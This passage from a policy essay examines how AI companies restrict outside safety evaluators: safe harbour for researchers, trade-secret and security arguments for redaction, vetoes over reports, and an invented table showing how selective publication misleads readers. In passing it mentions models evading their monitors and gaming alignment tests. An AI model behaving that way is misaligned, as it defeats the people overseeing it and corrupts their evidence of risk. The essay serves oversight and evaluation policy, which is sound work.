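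Registering researchers beforehand would save the company work. Suppose it flags 10,000 accounts in a month and 20 belong to genuine researchers. If every user could claim protection afterwards, the company might have to read thousands of false stories. With registration, it might have to check only 30 forms that match flagged accounts, including a few from impostors. A university could also vouch for its researchers and give them traceable keys, and would then answer for any misuse. This would reduce the company's control over who studies its models, as long as the company did not accept only friendly universities.

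Registration suits planned research better than accidental discoveries. The woman who received the lethal schedule while asking about her own medicine had no study to register. Southen tested Midjourney without a university's backing. A rule that covered only established institutions would have excluded both.

Judging conduct afterwards works better for people like them. This type of safe harbour protects anyone who can show that they followed the rules, whatever their job. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people would fail that test and remain liable. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can take its time examining the evidence. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a later judgement can't take back instructions that the model has already given to a terrorist.

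A company could keep its filters on under a safe harbour. The model could still refuse requests, and the company could block a dangerous answer while leaving the account open. For the most dangerous topics, the company could also pause an account immediately and investigate later, so long as the researcher had a quick and fair way to regain access.

Longpre and colleagues want suspended researchers to be able to appeal to an impartial reviewer from outside the company, with published criteria and a time limit such as 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic already let users appeal, but to their own support teams. An outside reviewer would be more credible when the suspended researcher had just embarrassed the company. But even 30 days without access could ruin a study of a model that the company is about to replace.

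The authors admit that they had not fully worked through the counterarguments and that the risk of misuse needs more empirical study. A developer could gather some of the evidence by trying the scheme on medical advice first and counting how many registered accounts belonged to impostors. A mistake there would do much less harm than one involving viruses.

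## What confidentiality protects and what it costs outside oversight

The worry that impostors will pose as researchers is part of a broader argument for secrecy, which is that some information helps people do harm. Companies also say that evaluators could expose trade secrets, that flaws take time to repair and that outsiders get facts wrong. Another argument is that companies would deny evaluators all access if they could not control what gets published. Each of these arguments supports some restriction, but usually a milder one than the contracts contain.

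### Trade secrets

The trade-secret argument works only if evaluators see information that rivals want, the information reaches those rivals, and they can use it. The company's loss must also outweigh what the public would gain. An evaluator who reads training records inside a company clearly sees information that rivals want, but one who only sends questions to a checkpoint sees much less.

A company that controls an evaluator's report can still lose information to a rival through a leak. METR (2026) gives some reason to take leaks seriously. In March attackers stole a key that let METR use public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses. A company could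 reasonably cite these incidents to ask its evaluators for better security, but not to ask for a veto over their conclusions.

Outsiders can hardly judge how much a rival would gain from a particular passage, and the companies have a large financial stake in the answer. Reuters notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings.

Anthropic and a committee of the British House of Commons are arguing about how far this kind of secrecy should go. The committee asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's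 business in Britain and Ireland, refused the request in a letter, calling the redacted information highly commercially sensitive. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might be a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. Anthropic could answer that every extra copy increases the risk of a leak, and that other parliaments would soon ask for copies too. But it could address much of this concern by letting committee members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies.

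Trade secrets justify narrow redactions in the public version of a report. These redactions should expire, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. Protecting trade secrets does not justify hiding the same passages from an authority that can keep them confidential, or giving a company approval over an evaluator's conclusions.

### Help for attackers and time for repairs

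A published finding helps attackers only if it is new to them and they can access the model. Outsiders cannot use an internal-only model unless somebody steals it, so the security argument for confidentiality is weakest for the models about which Transluce is barred from publishing anything.

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a detailed account of how one model evaded its monitor could teach a later model to do the same. That is a reason to leave out the method even when no human attacker could use it, but a poor reason to hide that the evasion happened, since OpenAI has published similar facts about its own models.

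A company can justify redacting the method and delaying release of the details when a finding contains a usable attack. Withholding the details permanently makes sense for something like a working recipe for a biological weapon, but an evaluator can report that a model produced one without publishing the recipe.

The need for repairs justifies a delay in disclosure with an end date, like the deadlines that Project Zero sets for software companies. This justification assumes that a repair is possible and that the company is working on it. Before a release, a company that needs a month to repair a model can also release it a month later, and the evaluator's silence in the meantime exposes no customers to the flaw. If the company releases the flawed model on schedule, customers need a warning more than they did before. The evaluator could then tell them what can go wrong while withholding the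 method.

None of this requires giving a company control over the whole report. An unrepaired flaw is a reason to withhold only the paragraph that describes it.

### Errors of fact

Evaluators make mistakes, and often only the company's staff can spot them. Anthropic's comments led METR to improve its review of another part of the company's August risk report, on models that misbehave when the stakes are high. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the changes as minor clarifications and an improvement to the methodology.

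A company can offer corrections like these without having the right to approve the report. For its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026, METR notified the companies by sending them a draft a week before publication, but did not ask their permission to publish. It then made minor edits for accuracy. A company that still disagrees can publish a reply, and OpenAI's reply would reach far more people than METR's report. Journalists similarly ask the subject of an article for comment but do not let the subject approve the article.

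Anthropic has made a narrower case for approval. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the company said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. New firms probably make more mistakes, but they are also in the weakest position to refuse an unreasonable request. Unless the review period has an end date, the company could extend it for a firm whose reports it dislikes.

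The developer should not have the last word on accuracy. OpenAI values outside assessors partly because they provide "additional protections against self-confirmation", and a developer gives up much of that protection if it can strike out any sentence it believes to be wrong. The risk of error justifies giving the developer a short delay, a look at the draft and a right of reply, but not the right to approve the text.

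### Control as the price of access

Companies admit evaluators voluntarily, so they can attach conditions. If a company would otherwise refuse, even a heavily restricted evaluation may be worth having, because the company can at least fix the problems the evaluator finds. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the practice as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Companies do sometimes refuse, as Anthropic did when it decided not to submit a model to the British institute.

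However, a company's first demands are weak evidence of what it would accept. According to Stan's summary of the Reuters report, both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later it announced terms under which it could not veto METR's assessments. Anthropic says the account does not fit all of its work with reviewers, and those talks may not have been with METR. Still, Anthropic evidently didn't need a veto to give an outside evaluator access.

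The spring report supports the same conclusion. Four companies let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning, although none had the right to approve the public report. To get this access, METR instead agreed that any company could leave the project silently before it approved the use of its non-public information.

Another problem with this argument is that it would justify any terms a company made a condition of access, even permanent silence. It gives an evaluator a reason to accept bad terms for now, as long as she can tell the public what they are, but it doesn't give the company a reason to demand them. It would also no longer hold if a law required access. *Key Institutional Considerations* also warns that, over time, people may get used to evaluation on the companies' terms and expect nothing more from it than what developers find useful.

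### Evidence that readers cannot check

Accountants can sign off a company's books in a sentence because they broadly agree on how to check them. AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to game the test. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on the opaque judgement of experts.

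This makes redacted evidence a bigger loss in AI than in a more mature field. In the letter, White accepts that the redactions make METR's work "hard for others to verify" and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

A few words missing from the public version of Anthropic's August risk report left readers with a less precise picture of how much AI had sped up the company's research. The public version described a significant speed-up that had not yet doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly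 two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left readers more confident than the company was. It is hard to see which trade secret required the omission, because the missing passage expressed doubt about a number and did not describe a method. The public learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions and could say so.

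Readers may also not know that anything is missing. In the spring report, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the removals are not marked in the text.

Other findings become public too late to affect the decision they concern. METR's November review of the August risk report covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared sixteen weeks after that date. A careful review takes time even without redactions, so confidentiality can explain only part of the gap, and outsiders cannot tell how much. The delay matters less if the evaluator warns the company in time and the company listens, but if the company ignores the warning, customers and lawmakers lose the chance to object.

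### Evaluators who want to be invited back

METR has been unusually frank about how its need for access affects what it writes. It said in the spring report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

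Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice, but readers can't check whether METR would have been as strict with a flattering claim. METR stands by its conclusions, and an organisation that wanted to deceive people is unlikely to have volunteered all this.

The missing comparisons are a clearer loss, because the report would give little help to a lawmaker who wants to know which of the four companies monitors its AI agents least carefully. None of the arguments for confidentiality justifies withholding this from the public.

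Payment can put the same pressure on an evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Under the current arrangement, Accenture has to decide how bluntly to write about its own client. If several developers paid into a common fund instead, none of them could punish a harsh report just by ending a contract.

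### Research that people do not attempt

The best data on deterred research come from computer security. In 2016, a working group set up by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published a survey of about 400 security researchers. Sixty per cent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw.

The survey is limited because it is ten years old, the researchers chose whether to take part, and the question was about what they might do. About nine in ten said they generally did coordinate disclosure in some way, so fear of legal action had not stopped most of them. A researcher who avoids the vendor because of the legal threat may still publish the finding without warning the vendor, which then loses the chance to fix the flaw first.

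The evidence on AI is thinner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that companies' terms of service suppress safety research, and cites a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour. The signatures show that many people in the field share the concern, but not how many tests anyone gave up.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) likewise warns that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Its source for this is the 2024 safe harbour proposal, whose evidence of deterred research was anecdotal. Later reports that repeat the claim on that basis add no independent evidence for it.

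Interviews can get closer to the people concerned. The interviewers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) asked people what prevented them from doing the evaluations they wanted to do. They promised anonymity and invited interviewees to say if they were not permitted to answer a question. But someone under a strict NDA may have to decline the questions that would reveal its effect, so any survey of AI red-teamers is likely to underestimate how much NDAs restrain them.

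OpenAI and Anthropic could supply better figures. They presumably know how many times evaluators asked for permission to publish something, how many of those requests the company approved, and how long it took to answer. They could release those three numbers each year without revealing anything about a model.

### An invented example: selective publication

Suppose evaluators produce one evaluation each of 1,000 models in a year, and 30 per cent of the evaluations are unfavourable. Suppose also that companies let half of the unfavourable evaluations and 95 per cent of the favourable ones be published. These percentages are made up, because nobody outside the companies knows the true ones.

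| Result | Published | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Favourable | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

Someone who reads every published report will find that 150 of the 815, or 18 per cent, are unfavourable. Although every report is honest, she will think the models are much safer than they are.

If she knows about all 1,000 evaluations, she can correct for this. Of the 185 that never appeared, 150 were unfavourable, so a missing report has an 81 per cent chance of being unfavourable. A company that realised this would have a reason to publish a mediocre result, since readers would otherwise assume something worse. Economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this logic in separate papers in 1981. If buyers know that a seller has the information and could prove it, they will treat silence as a bad sign.

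Her correction depends on companies releasing favourable evaluations more readily than unfavourable ones. If they published half of each kind, 30 per cent of the missing evaluations would be unfavourable, the same share as in the whole set, and she could infer nothing from a missing report.

It also fails if the companies keep the existence of the evaluations secret. Suppose that developers made 5,000 models and checkpoints that year, and evaluators tested only 1,000 of them. The reader now sees 815 with a report and 4,185 without one. Of those 4,185, 150 had an unfavourable evaluation, so the probability that any one of them did is under 4 per cent. She cannot tell a model that failed its test from the 4,000 that nobody tested. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt is enough to let a company withhold bad news from investors.

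The option of a silent exit from METR's spring project created the same uncertainty. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part to the end, but readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined, saw where the work was heading and left. They do know that this could have happened, because METR disclosed the option.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues measured the effect of selective publication in medical research, using 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. In the published literature, 94 per cent of the trials appeared positive, but only 51 per cent were positive by the agency's own analysis. Turner's group could count the unpublished trials because the agency had a record of them.

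AI evaluators could keep a similar register by recording each test when it begins, with the company's name and the date but not the model's name. If a company objects that the entry would hint at an unreleased model, the evaluators could publish the entry six months later. OpenAI has already done something like this by announcing its embedded pilots in advance, so people will notice if Apollo's two promised reports never appear.

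### Whether an unused veto matters

METR's notes on its reviews suggest that companies have rarely, if ever, made METR change a conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic had especially broad power over their review and could have vetoed it or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work. METR (2026) also criticised an Anthropic report in May, which a company that wanted only praise would have tried hard to prevent.

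This evidence counts for something, but it comes from published reviews. Readers will never see a review that a company vetoed, and if the contract also kept the veto secret, they would not learn of the veto either. Jurkovic and colleagues can vouch for their own review but not for other evaluators' work. METR could make the record much more convincing by stating how many of its reviews, if any, went unpublished.

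There have also been few hard cases. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal report. If evaluators had written only two alarming reviews, a company that would block one in three would still have a 44 per cent chance of letting both through, and its record would look perfect.

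A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator may leave out a harsh sentence so that the company approves the rest. But evaluators would probably feel some of this pressure without a veto. METR made its admissions about unflattering claims and redactions after a project in which no company had the right to approve the report. It was worried about its relationships with the companies, and a better publication clause would not remove that worry.

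A company that never intends to use its veto gains little by keeping it. If it fears that a draft will contain a secret, a narrow right to redact is enough. Anthropic appears to have accepted this for METR, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms to govern their future work. But the company still signs off on new evaluators' reports, and there is no record yet of how it uses that power with them.
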